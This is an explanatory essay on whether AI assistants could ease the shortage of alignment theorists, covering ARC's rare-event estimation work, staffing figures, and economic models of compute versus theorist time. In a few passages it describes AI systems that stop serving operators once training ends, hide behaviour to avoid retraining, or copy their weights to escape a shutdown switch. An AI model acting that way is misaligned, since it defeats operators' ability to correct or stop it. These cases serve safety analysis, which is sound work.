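# Whether AI research assistants could relax the talent limit on alignment theory

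## What alignment theorists do and why they are scarce

Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment theorists write definitions, state conjectures, prove theorems and look for counterexamples, much as pure mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists do. They make up a small part of alignment research, which is mostly experimental. Experimental researchers train models, observe how they behave and change the training when the behaviour is bad. Alignment theory may be under a talent limit, meaning that more money would not produce more good research because too few people can do the work. If AI models could do enough of that work, funders could get more theory by paying for computing time. How plausible that is depends on what theorists do, which includes several quite different kinds of work.

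Alignment theorists and experimenters differ in method. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rejects a training method as soon as its researchers can see any plausible story about how the method eventually breaks down, so they can discard most proposals without building anything. An experimenter would want to see the failure happen in an actual model. ARC concedes that its approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but the approach lets a few people consider many ideas quickly. Even among safety groups, ARC has a reputation for abstraction, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there.

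Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, lists nine theory programmes, including ARC's. In another, the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy and a few colleagues are trying to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AIs and specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute work on what the survey calls asymptotic guarantees. They try to prove that a safety procedure would succeed in the limit, given good enough human data, enough training time and a large enough network.

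### Five tasks

A theorist's work divides roughly into five tasks. Choosing a problem means deciding which concern about AI deserves the next months of effort. Formulating it means turning that vague concern into a precise question whose answer would bear on it. Solving means finding a proof or an algorithm. Checking means making sure that the proof is valid or that the algorithm does what its designers claim. Judging means deciding whether the result, if correct, matters for the original concern. Researchers repeat these tasks many times, rarely in order.

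Successful formulation produces a well-posed problem, which is a question stated precisely enough that other people can check a proposed answer without judging what its author meant. If the problem is mathematical, a machine can do much of the checking. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but they do not assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

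### ARC's programme, task by task

ARC's work starts from the worry that an AI system could pass every test and still undermine human control in some rare situation. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Jacob Hilton (2024) gives the standard example of a system that reasons about the objective of its own training and stops serving its operators when it detects clues that training is over. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021 and returned in 2026 to direct it, describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) how a model could undermine control without long-term scheming. In his example, developers penalise bad behaviour and the model simply learns to avoid penalties. For a powerful enough model, that could include stopping people from noticing the behaviour and retraining the model.

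Many research projects could follow from this worry, and ARC had to choose one. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. ARC narrowed its aim from alignment in general to alignment on unfamiliar inputs, then to mathematical explanations of why a network behaves as it does, then to estimating the probability of rare outputs. It first tried this last problem on small language models, where Hilton reports that its method beat plain sampling but not red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that produce the rare output. The group then moved to simpler networks, according to a talk titled *Low probability estimation*. A group of this kind has to keep spending time on choosing what to work on. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*,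 a 2023 notice from the Alignment Research Center, says the team spends a significant portion of its time on questions of research priority.

Formulation turned the worry into a number. Eric Neyman, in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), takes a model $M$ and adds a second program $C$, a catastrophe detector, which reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. For inputs $x$ from some distribution $D$, the quantity of interest is

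$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right],$$

the probability of a catastrophe. Developers who could compute it could train the model to push it down. The obvious way to estimate it is sampling: run the network on many inputs and average the results. Sampling fails when catastrophes are rare. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, and a sampler would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find that out. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each of them separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply.

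The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use this kind of structural knowledge automatically, through mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without running it on many inputs. Neyman illustrates the difference with a network that takes $n$ bits and returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling those inputs gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of zero, and has no structural reason to expect other inputs to resemble those hundred, gives $100/2^n$. The sampling estimate is usually better, but a deceptive model would exploit it by behaving well on the inputs that people check. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives its working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour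 looks like seen behaviour, for the whole model or any component of it.

Stating a general conjecture took more than one attempt. The matching sampling principle holds, roughly, that for every network architecture there is a mechanistic estimator which, given a short explanation of the particular network, does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. In Neyman's first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so an estimator could meet the requirement without any understanding of the network. That version would have been easy to prove, but the proof would have shown nothing about catastrophes. Neyman's revised version gives the network a second input, a context, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts, because a short explanation cannot list the answer for every context. An earlier ARC paper, summarised in *Research update*, proposed a formal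 property for heuristic estimators but rejected it after running into barriers even in small and simple cases. It left open how to formalise the principle behind the property.

ARC reached a fully well-posed problem in the simplest case of the principle, networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a plain layered network (an MLP) with $n$ neurons in each layer, weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, and standard normal inputs. The task is to estimate the average output of that particular network with a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each, so the total number of operations grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

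Their solution describes the distribution of activity in each layer by its cumulants, instead of sending inputs through the network. Cumulants are summary numbers in which the first are means, the next are covariances, and the later ones measure departure from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input and calculates those of each layer in turn. Multiplication by the weights transforms them by a simple rule. The non-linear function inside each neuron is harder to handle, so the algorithm approximates it with the first few terms of a series. The error this introduces through covariances between different neurons fades as the network widens, because those covariances shrink. The variance of a single neuron does not shrink, and neither does its share of the error, so the algorithm has to treat these repeated-index terms separately. Storing the cumulants more compactly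 reduces the computation required to the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$, an improvement by a factor of the width, for networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small error targets.

Wu and colleagues check their work with full proofs and a set of experiments. The theorems assume polynomial functions inside the neurons, while the experiments mostly use ReLU, a standard non-polynomial function. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their account of how the error grows with depth remains a conjecture.

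It is harder to judge how much a result about random networks helps with alignment, because such networks have learned nothing and pose no danger. Wu and colleagues report that their advantage over sampling grows as the event in question gets rarer, which matters for catastrophes. But Winer writes that the full plan still needs tools that spot structure as training adds it, ways to handle real-world inputs, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards. He adds that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about learned structure. ARC also hopes to detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, but it has not yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. One outside commenter on Hilton's overview raised a more general objection, which no theorem about random networks could settle. The commenter said that only loose, associative arguments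 supported placing such explanations at the root of the whole programme. Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since the work began, and said that his reply did not fully rebut it.

### Two bets

Christiano rests the programme on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He argues that when people have noticed a surprising pattern, such as simulated billiard balls favouring one side of the table or a search algorithm solving far more puzzles than expected, they have essentially always come to understand why. Most practising mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief. Neural networks are the obvious exception so far. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks that networks differ from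 other computations only in size and complexity, and that this bet is very likely right.

He is less confident in the bet that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure of small adjustments that trains a network, found the behaviours, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds. In Neyman's precise version of the hope, the explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a network costs as much as training it, the total cost doubles, which he considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. One obstacle comes from cryptography. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a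 network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

Overall, Christiano estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He adds that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. These are one person's guesses, and he has just committed his own working time to the programme, but he is not overselling it.

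### How short of people the field is

Arb Research's survey estimates how many full-time researchers each line of work employs.

| Line of work | Kind | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimising their output) | Experimental | More than 500 |
| Tests of model capabilities | Experimental | 100 or more |
| Reading concepts from a model's internal activity | Experimental | 50–100 |
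| Asymptotic guarantees | Theory | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's programme) | Theory | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (how systems form concepts) | Theory | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | 3 |

Estimates for eight of the nine theory programmes total between 14 and 73 people, with some people listed under more than one programme. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they are not specialists in most of the work. Still, the gap with experimental work is too large for any plausible correction to close.

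A low head count could reflect a lack of able people, paid posts or interest, and the history of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers some evidence about which. In early 2022, according to its *ARC is hiring!*, ARC had two researchers, offered $150,000 to $400,000 a year and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. In 2023 it had three permanent researchers and up to three temporary ones, and in January 2024 it paused hiring. By 2025 it had four permanent researchers, and that April it paused hiring again, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*. The salary range had not changed. The 2026 paper on random networks has six authors with ARC addresses, though *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from the AI safety training programme MATS, now lists one of them, George Robinson, as independent. Christiano expects rapid growth in the coming months, though ARC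 also hoped for significant growth in 2022.

So the group added only about two permanent researchers in three years, despite good pay and a declared wish to expand. That looks like a talent limit, but the pauses suggest there may be other limits, though neither notice gives a reason for them. A group that only lacked good applicants would have little reason to stop accepting applications. The pauses would make more sense if senior staff had no time left to select and supervise newcomers, or if the budget was tight. Supervision does take time, since trainees in the MATS stream at ARC meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. Lack of interest may also play a part, since Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this type of work.

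People in the field often say it is short of talent. MATS's *Recruiting Lead*, a job advertisement of August 2026, calls reducing risks from unaligned AI the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained problem". MATS trains such talent, so it is hardly neutral, and the phrase covers all of AI safety, not just theory. The advertisement also supports the opposite view, because MATS is hiring to double its team in the belief that ambitious researchers from many backgrounds could contribute.

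On that opposite view, the talent shortage comes from a shortage of money. Funders could pay for wider searches, for longer training, and for mathematicians to leave secure posts and change fields. If trainers are the bottleneck, funders could pay to train more of them. The careers of ARC's staff give this view some support. Robinson came from algebraic number theory and Winer from physics. ARC asks for a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science but does not require earlier work on alignment. Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory to alignment, advertised for three research scientists in spring 2026 without requiring in-depth familiarity with that theory. There are far more trained mathematicians than the few dozen people in Arb Research's count.

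The two sides may be talking about different tasks. ARC's 2023 notice describes some matrix problems as self-contained and well-posed, and so suitable for prizes, while much of its other research falls between formal problems and informal questions. Winer makes a similar distinction. He thinks it is easy to hand the work of extending the estimators to new kinds of network to academics who already know the relevant mathematics. ARC has also opened a public contest on the random-network problem. The problem of real-world data still requires too much background to hand over. Deciding what a model should align to requires understanding both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem, and Winer writes that these "don't coexist in many people at the moment".

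Funders can therefore already hire people from outside the field to solve problems. Adding people who can formulate problems and judge solutions is slower, because newcomers have to learn those skills from the handful who have them, and not all newcomers stay. In a 2025 notice, ARC said it expected to invite only a third to a half of its visiting researchers to join full-time. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that the group will know within 6 to 12 months, which is much less than the several years a doctorate takes.

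## The economic argument for buying theory with compute

If people who can formulate alignment problems take years to train, a funder may ask whether computing time could do some of their work. People who answer yes can mean at least three things, and each would lead the funder to spend money differently.

The most modest version of the argument is that AI research assistants let each existing theorist produce more. On this productivity claim, compute complements theorists by making their hours more valuable, which strengthens the case for hiring good ones. But the number of theorists then limits how much a funder can usefully spend on compute. If fifty theorists, which is within Arb Research's range for the whole field, shared $100 million of compute a year, each would have to find a use for $2 million of it, five times the top of ARC's salary range.

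A bolder version of the argument is that AI help could let people with less expertise do theorists' work. A number theorist who has never studied alignment might learn the background from a model and have it criticise early drafts. Most of the money would then go to salaries and training for new people, with compute used to support them. Someone would still have to tell the newcomers' good results from their bad ones, so senior theorists' workload could rise before it fell.

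The boldest version of the argument is that compute can produce theory with almost no theorist time. Funders could then buy results much as they buy server capacity, and the talent limit would disappear. This replacement claim implies that output keeps rising with the compute budget, even if the number of theorists stays the same. The productivity claim, that assistants make each theorist faster, does not imply this, because doubling every theorist's speed doubles the field's output only once.

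### Kumar's case

In May 2026, Yudhister Kumar argued for spending heavily on compute. He starts from a forecast that AI will be close to superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027. By this he means that, for almost any well-specified problem, an OpenAI model will find proofs more efficiently than anyone except possibly a single expert.

Next, he claims that AI is improving at mathematics significantly faster than at automating AI research, which he calls a qualitative judgement. For comparison, he cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose median dates were June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If those dates are right, the gap would last one to two years.

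Kumar infers that there will be a period when people's ability to rigorously understand and verify AI behaviour grows faster than AI capabilities do. This also assumes that the important questions about AI behaviour can become well-posed problems, since cheap proofs of unrelated theorems would not make any model easier to understand. Kumar partly allows for this, because he thinks how well people can use the period depends on tools for writing specifications (precise statements of what to prove), tools for getting the best work out of models, and institutions that can turn more capital into more useful output.

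His last factual premise is that "basically no one" he knows of is working on ways to turn more than $100 million of compute credits into mathematics that matters for safety. He lists a few partial exceptions: Convergent, which is incubating an organisation to work on specifications; Theorem, which works on formal verification; Fulcrum, which works on getting better performance out of models; and ARIA, a British government research funder that supports formal methods broadly. Kumar reports an estimate of $105–145 million for total investment in these organisations, including $79 million for one programme, Safeguarded AI.

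An AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, produced that estimate, so its details deserve little trust. A single programme accounts for between half and three-quarters of it. Much of the money also goes to formal verification (usually proving that software meets its specification) rather than to alignment theory in the sense used here. But even ten times Kumar's estimate would be small beside the $37–100 billion a year he expects philanthropists to have to give soon.

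Kumar adds that the tight constraints are institutions and talent, not capital, which makes it harder to read his argument as a case for simply buying compute. If he is right, a funder who bought $100 million of credits would find few people able to use them well, and would first have to pay for those people and their organisations. They may be easier to find than theorists, because much of the work is engineering, but a shortage of them would replace the shortage of theorists as the limit. Kumar also describes conceptual progress as a joint project of people and AI, and does not think the machinery should replace human choices. His position is therefore stronger than the productivity claim but weaker than the replacement claim.

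He concludes that theory is worth more than it used to be, because AI is making guarantees cheaper. Those guarantees are more valuable if alignment turns out to be hard. If it is easy, ordinary experimental methods may be enough.

### Whether theory would help capabilities as much

One commenter asked Kumar which theoretical framework is more useful for safety than for making AI more capable. If none is, cheap theory would speed up both, and safety would make no relative gain during the period he hopes for.

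One reply was that theory has hardly affected the development of deep learning in the past twenty years, so more of it should do little for developers. The one exception cited was muP, a mathematically derived method for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. A sceptic answered that many results are just not useful for capabilities yet. For example, a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to better training algorithms, and work on how networks represent the processes they predict might lead to new ways of steering models that also improve their performance.

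Another reply was that developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, while safety requires building something that works every time. This is a better argument than the appeal to history because it explains the pattern and gives a reason to expect it to continue. But it only shows that safety needs theory more than capabilities do, and capability researchers could still use the same theorems.

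Training AI research assistants to reason well about vague questions, which have no answer to check against, would probably also make them better at AI research in general and so shorten the period Kumar wants to use. Funders who pay to make models better at formulating problems take this risk, which they could largely avoid by only paying to run existing models on well-posed problems.

### A time budget for one result

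How much compute can add depends on which of a theorist's tasks it speeds up. The following hours are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that a result takes 100 theorist-hours: 30 to choose and formulate the problem, 50 to prove the theorem and 20 to check the proof. AI then makes proof ten times cheaper in theorist time and checking twice as cheap. The result now takes

$$30 + \frac{50}{10} + \frac{20}{2} = 45 \text{ hours},$$

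so the theorist produces $100/45$, or about 2.2, times as many results. If proof and checking took no theorist time at all, the 30 hours of choice and formulation would remain, and the gain would be $100/30$, or about 3.3.

Better theorem-proving soon stops mattering much in this example. Once the total is down to 45 hours, making proof another ten times faster saves only four and a half hours and raises the gain to about 2.5. Halving the time for choice and formulation would save 15 hours and raise the gain to 3.3, the same as eliminating all the time spent on proof and checking. But if machine-written proofs were long and obscure, and took twice as long to check as the theorist's own, the total would be 75 hours and the gain only 1.3.

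The limit depends heavily on the 30 hours of formulation. If proof and checking took no time, the gain would be 20-fold for a problem that needs 5 hours of formulation out of 100, but only 1.25-fold for one that needs 80. ARC's programme contains problems of both kinds, so a single figure for "theory" could mislead a funder badly.

The calculation also assumes that theorists keep doing the same mix of tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, explains why this assumption understates the gain. It distinguishes the time AI saves on people's old tasks, the increase in the value of what they produce, and the time AI saves on the tasks they choose once they have it. Under simplifying assumptions, the increase in value lies between the two time savings, because people shift towards work that AI has made faster. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day between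 documents, which take an hour each, and pieces of code, which take five hours each before AI and one hour after. The gain is 67 percent on the old tasks, 200 percent on the new ones and 124 percent in value.

The figure of 2.2 is a gain on old tasks, so it is a lower bound of this kind. Suppose instead that theorists kept dividing their time 30, 50 and 20 percent, and that the value of their work was the product of the three outputs, each raised to the power of its share of time. The gain would be $10^{0.5} \times 2^{0.2}$, or about 3.6, which is above the supposed limit of 3.3. This is possible because extra proofs now partly make up for scarce formulation. A theorist who is unsure which of ten versions of a conjecture is right could ask for a proof or a counterexample for all ten, instead of thinking for a week about which to try. Even if AI cannot invent good concepts, it makes the consequences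 of a definition much easier to test, as noted in the discussion of Kumar's argument.

This reasoning can also overstate AI's value. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive METR's inequality for someone who divides a fixed amount of time to produce the most value. METR notes that this person must also know how much AI speeds up each task, which people often do not. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls a trial from the previous year in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Tools have improved since, but this error is a reason to discount theorists' own estimates. METR also warns of "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. A theorist might, for example, prove dozens of theorems about a definition that nobody needs.

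### When theorist time sets a ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(aL^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the output of theory, $L$ is theorist time, $K$ is compute, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is large, they are nearly interchangeable.

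If $\sigma$ is below 1, then $\rho$ is negative, and $K^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Output approaches $a^{1/\rho}L$, which depends only on theorist time. Take $a = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, so that $\rho = -1$. The function becomes

$$Y = \frac{2LK}{L+K}.$$

With $L = K = 1$, output is 1. Increasing compute to nine units raises output to 1.8, and no amount of compute raises it beyond 2.

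If $\sigma$ is above 1, then $\rho$ is positive, and output grows without limit as compute grows. Even with no theorists, output is $Y = (1-a)^{1/\rho}K$, which is the strongest form of the replacement claim. If $\sigma = 1$, the function becomes $L^{a}K^{1-a}$. Output still has no upper limit, but it is zero without theorists, and with $a = 0.5$, ten times the theory takes a hundred times the compute.

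The next table gives output for one unit of theorist time and $a = 0.5$, compared with an output of 1 when $K = 1$.

| Elasticity σ | 10 units of compute | 100 units of compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At ten times the compute, output differs by a factor of less than two and a half between the top and bottom rows. That difference would be hard to detect in a small trial, especially as nobody has a good unit for measuring theory. A funder who saw output double after a first large purchase of compute could not safely conclude that a second would double it again.

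Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a similar function from separate research tasks, which connects it to the time budget. In his model, AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and people must do the rest, while $\sigma$ measures how far plenty of one task's output makes up for a shortage of another's. With unlimited compute, research output cannot exceed

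$$L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

If AI can do proof and checking but not choice and formulation, $\alpha$ is 0.7. Setting $\sigma$ to zero then gives a ceiling of $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, the same as the time budget's. The time budget therefore makes the harshest possible assumption about substitution, that no number of extra proofs can make up for a missing problem. The ceiling rises to 11 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and to 22 when it is 0.61.

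In the same model, machine labour at first adds to human labour, because people can leave proof and checking to the machines and spend more time on formulation. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, this lasts until the machines supply about 2.3 theorists' worth of work for every human theorist. For a field of fifty people, that would be roughly 117 extra theorists, a large gain by the field's current standards. Beyond that point, the ceiling begins to matter and each further unit of compute adds less.

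### What the published estimates measure

Researchers have tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research because it affects whether AI could accelerate its own development without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rose steeply, which gave an estimate of 2.58 and suggested that compute and staff are close substitutes.

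Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run. Those models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that experiments and researchers are near-perfect complements. The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured. The data are also weak, because they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about one year at OpenAI.

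Other authors have borrowed a value for the elasticity of substitution or argued for one. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and he allows anything from 0 to 0.83. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of 1 between compute and scientists and tests how much that assumption matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing but considers such figures too low for AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two and they cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The note's own guess is equivalent to about 0.83 to 1.

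Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes they used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work were perfect complements, code output could at most have doubled, however fast AI made the coding. He infers a $\sigma$ of at least 0.5 between coding and other work, provided that the new code is as good as the old and that contributors divide their time sensibly. He doubts both conditions, and notes that others at METR disagree with his analysis.

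### Why theory could differ

All these estimates concern either the wider economy or research that is mostly experimental. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas on models, from inference compute, which runs the AI research assistants. Under Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, AI makes researchers' labour abundant, but progress stalls because there is not enough experimental compute to test all their ideas. Alignment theory needs few large experiments, so it largely avoids this shortage.

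A funder of theory would mainly buy inference compute, and people would be the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues also describe this case. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste, human labour limits progress and extra inference compute becomes less valuable. None of the published estimates measures how strong this effect is for theory.

Substitution may be easier in theoretical work than in experimental work, because a proof assistant can reject a wrong proof without taking up anyone's time. A funder can therefore pay for a thousand attempts, run them in parallel, and keep the one that passes. But this only works once somebody has stated a well-posed problem. Experimenters usually have a number to improve, such as a model's score on a test, while ARC needed more than one attempt to state its matching sampling principle in a form worth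 proving. If only people can formulate such problems, as some theorists argue, $\sigma$ could stay low however good AI becomes at proofs.

The value may also change with time. Forethought notes that long-run estimates of substitution tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever has become abundant. Theorists might similarly spend more of their time writing precise problems for AI models to work on, or arrange their research programmes so that more of the questions have checkable answers. Early results from groups that add an AI model without changing how they work could then understate what compute will eventually do.

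A funder controls only part of this. Tadepalli points out that in standard growth models, enough weak researchers can match any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would be able to outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it is no more plausible in alignment theory. Spending on inference buys more copies of a model but does not raise the share of tasks the model can do. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, raising that share from 70 to 85 percent would lift the ceiling from 11 times today's output to 44 times. In the example, the only tasks left to automate are choice and formulation.

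## The argument that formulating the problem stays scarce

Several researchers expect people to go on doing the choice and formulation for years, however good AI becomes at proofs. Their argument has four steps:

1. The hard part of alignment theory is formulation.
2. No automatic check can show whether a formal statement captures the concern behind it.
3. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a machine can check the answers.
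4. Each useful result therefore still needs a scarce theorist's judgement.

If these claims are right, theorists' time will soon limit what a funder can gain by buying compute. The claim about automatic checks is nearly a logical truth, but the others are matters of degree, and the value of compute depends on how far they hold.

### Whether formulation is the hard part

In reply to Kumar's case for spending on compute, one commenter said they knew of basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much in dealing with advanced AI. The commenter argued that anyone who reduces a scientific or philosophical problem to a mathematical one has usually done most of the work of solving it, and that nobody has a general procedure for making that reduction. They added that even physics and economics have very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite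 researchers. Another commenter thought that alignment needs better conceptual insight more than it needs proof-based guarantees, and Kumar agreed.

David Africa makes a similar claim in more detail in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), a note he wrote in March to guide his team's research and grants. He divides alignment work into four kinds.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
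|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Finding a new proof strategy | Continuing progress, perhaps slower in theory than in experiments |
| Formalisation | Turning a vague concern into a precise question | About a twofold gain, with no step change within 18 months |
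| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

He calls the task of formulation "formalisation". One of his examples is the "persona" of an AI model, the character it seems to adopt. A theorist could define a persona as a state that the model tends to return to, a hidden variable that explains its behaviour, or a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different theorems, and a theorist cannot tell from the mathematics alone which definition captures what worries people about personas.

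Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this stage. Three of the five include an explicit statement that the right precise questions have not been found. That is a small sample from one team, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin".

There is also evidence against this argument. ARC's problem about random networks is well-posed, and solving it still took a lot of mathematics. Kumar places problems on a scale from software, where programmers have long experience specifying what a program should do, to psychology and the properties of minds, which he concedes may be central to solving alignment in full generality. He puts problems such as breaking a neural network down into circuits, meaning parts with identifiable functions, between the two and considers them fairly close to a formal statement. The commenter who saw almost no useful mathematical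 problems also said that one pivotal problem would be enough, if someone could make it tractable.

So formulating the problem is probably the main obstacle for the broadest questions, such as what it means for an AI to share a person's goals, but this is less clear for narrower questions. A funder could spend a fair amount on the narrower questions before running out of them, although the commenters would doubt that the answers matter much.

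### The specification gap

A specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement says and what its author wanted it to capture. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that developers want operators to be able to shut down an AI agent at any time. The agent runs on a machine with an off switch. A theorist writes $D$ for the set of actions that disconnect, block or damage the switch, and $\pi(h)$ for the action that the agent takes after a history $h$ of everything it has observed and done. The theorem to prove is

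$$\pi(h) \notin D \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

An AI research assistant finds a proof, and Lean accepts it. The agent then copies its weights to a rented server that has no off switch. The theorem is still true because copying files is not in $D$. When the operators press the switch, only the original stops.

The theorist could add copying to $D$, but the agent might then train a new model on its own outputs, or pay someone to run software that does the same job. Forbidding it to start any program or deal with any person would prevent both, but would leave the agent of little use. The developers wanted nothing pursuing the agent's goals to keep running once someone presses the switch. To write that down, the theorist has to define what it means for a program to pursue a goal, which alignment theorists have been working on for years.

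Lean cannot catch the mistake because it checks the proof but takes the definition of $D$ as given, and the file doesn't state what the developers actually want. For the same reason, Lean would accept a theorem about agents that satisfy contradictory conditions. No such agents exist, so any statement about all of them is true.

There are partial remedies. The theorist could write the developers' wish as a second formal statement and ask for a proof that the first implies it. Here, a good prover would instead return the copying agent as a counterexample. The second statement may have a gap of its own, but it might be shorter and easier to judge. An AI research assistant could also search for strange behaviour that the theorem permits and show it to a person. Recognising that a copy without a switch is a problem takes much less skill than thinking of it. ARC's first version of the matching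 sampling principle had a similar gap, because the explanation could contain the answer. That flaw is easy to see once someone has pointed it out.

Kumar accepts that the gap is serious, and he expects it to be the source of most worthless output once AI is close to superhuman at proofs. Formulation would then account for a larger share of errors, even if AI reduces the total number. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of software-testing tools who likes formal verification also complains that many papers claim too much for it.

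### Three ways of checking research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), who now works at the AI company Anthropic, considers how people could evaluate alignment research that AI systems produce. He sorts research by how people can check it. Some research makes predictions that researchers can test by experiment. They can check other work by formal methods, which for him include a mathematician reading a proof as well as a proof assistant. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about its claims. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the long-term future and some political debates.

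He groups the first two under "normal science" and thinks people have a good record of judging it. He thinks their record with conceptual research seems much weaker, because disagreements there are widespread and persistent. The classification does not depend on how much conceptual thinking the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

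Alignment theory includes both formal and conceptual research. Proofs belong to formal methods, but Carlsmith observes that much of the contribution of formal alignment work is supposed to be the formalisation itself, and that formal methods cannot show whether a formalisation is adequate. He therefore lists several mathematical papers as conceptual research, including attempts to formalise agency and an attempt by Christiano and others to formalise when a model can be defended against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

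A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* called these categories a distraction from a simpler scale of how easy work is to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this scale is what matters in the end, but he wanted to explain what makes work easy to verify, and thought that experiments and formal methods are among the main reasons. The simpler scale suits alignment theory better in one respect, because a definition can become easier to judge as researchers work out its consequences, even though no theorem proves that it is the right one.

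### Whether AI will lag at formulation

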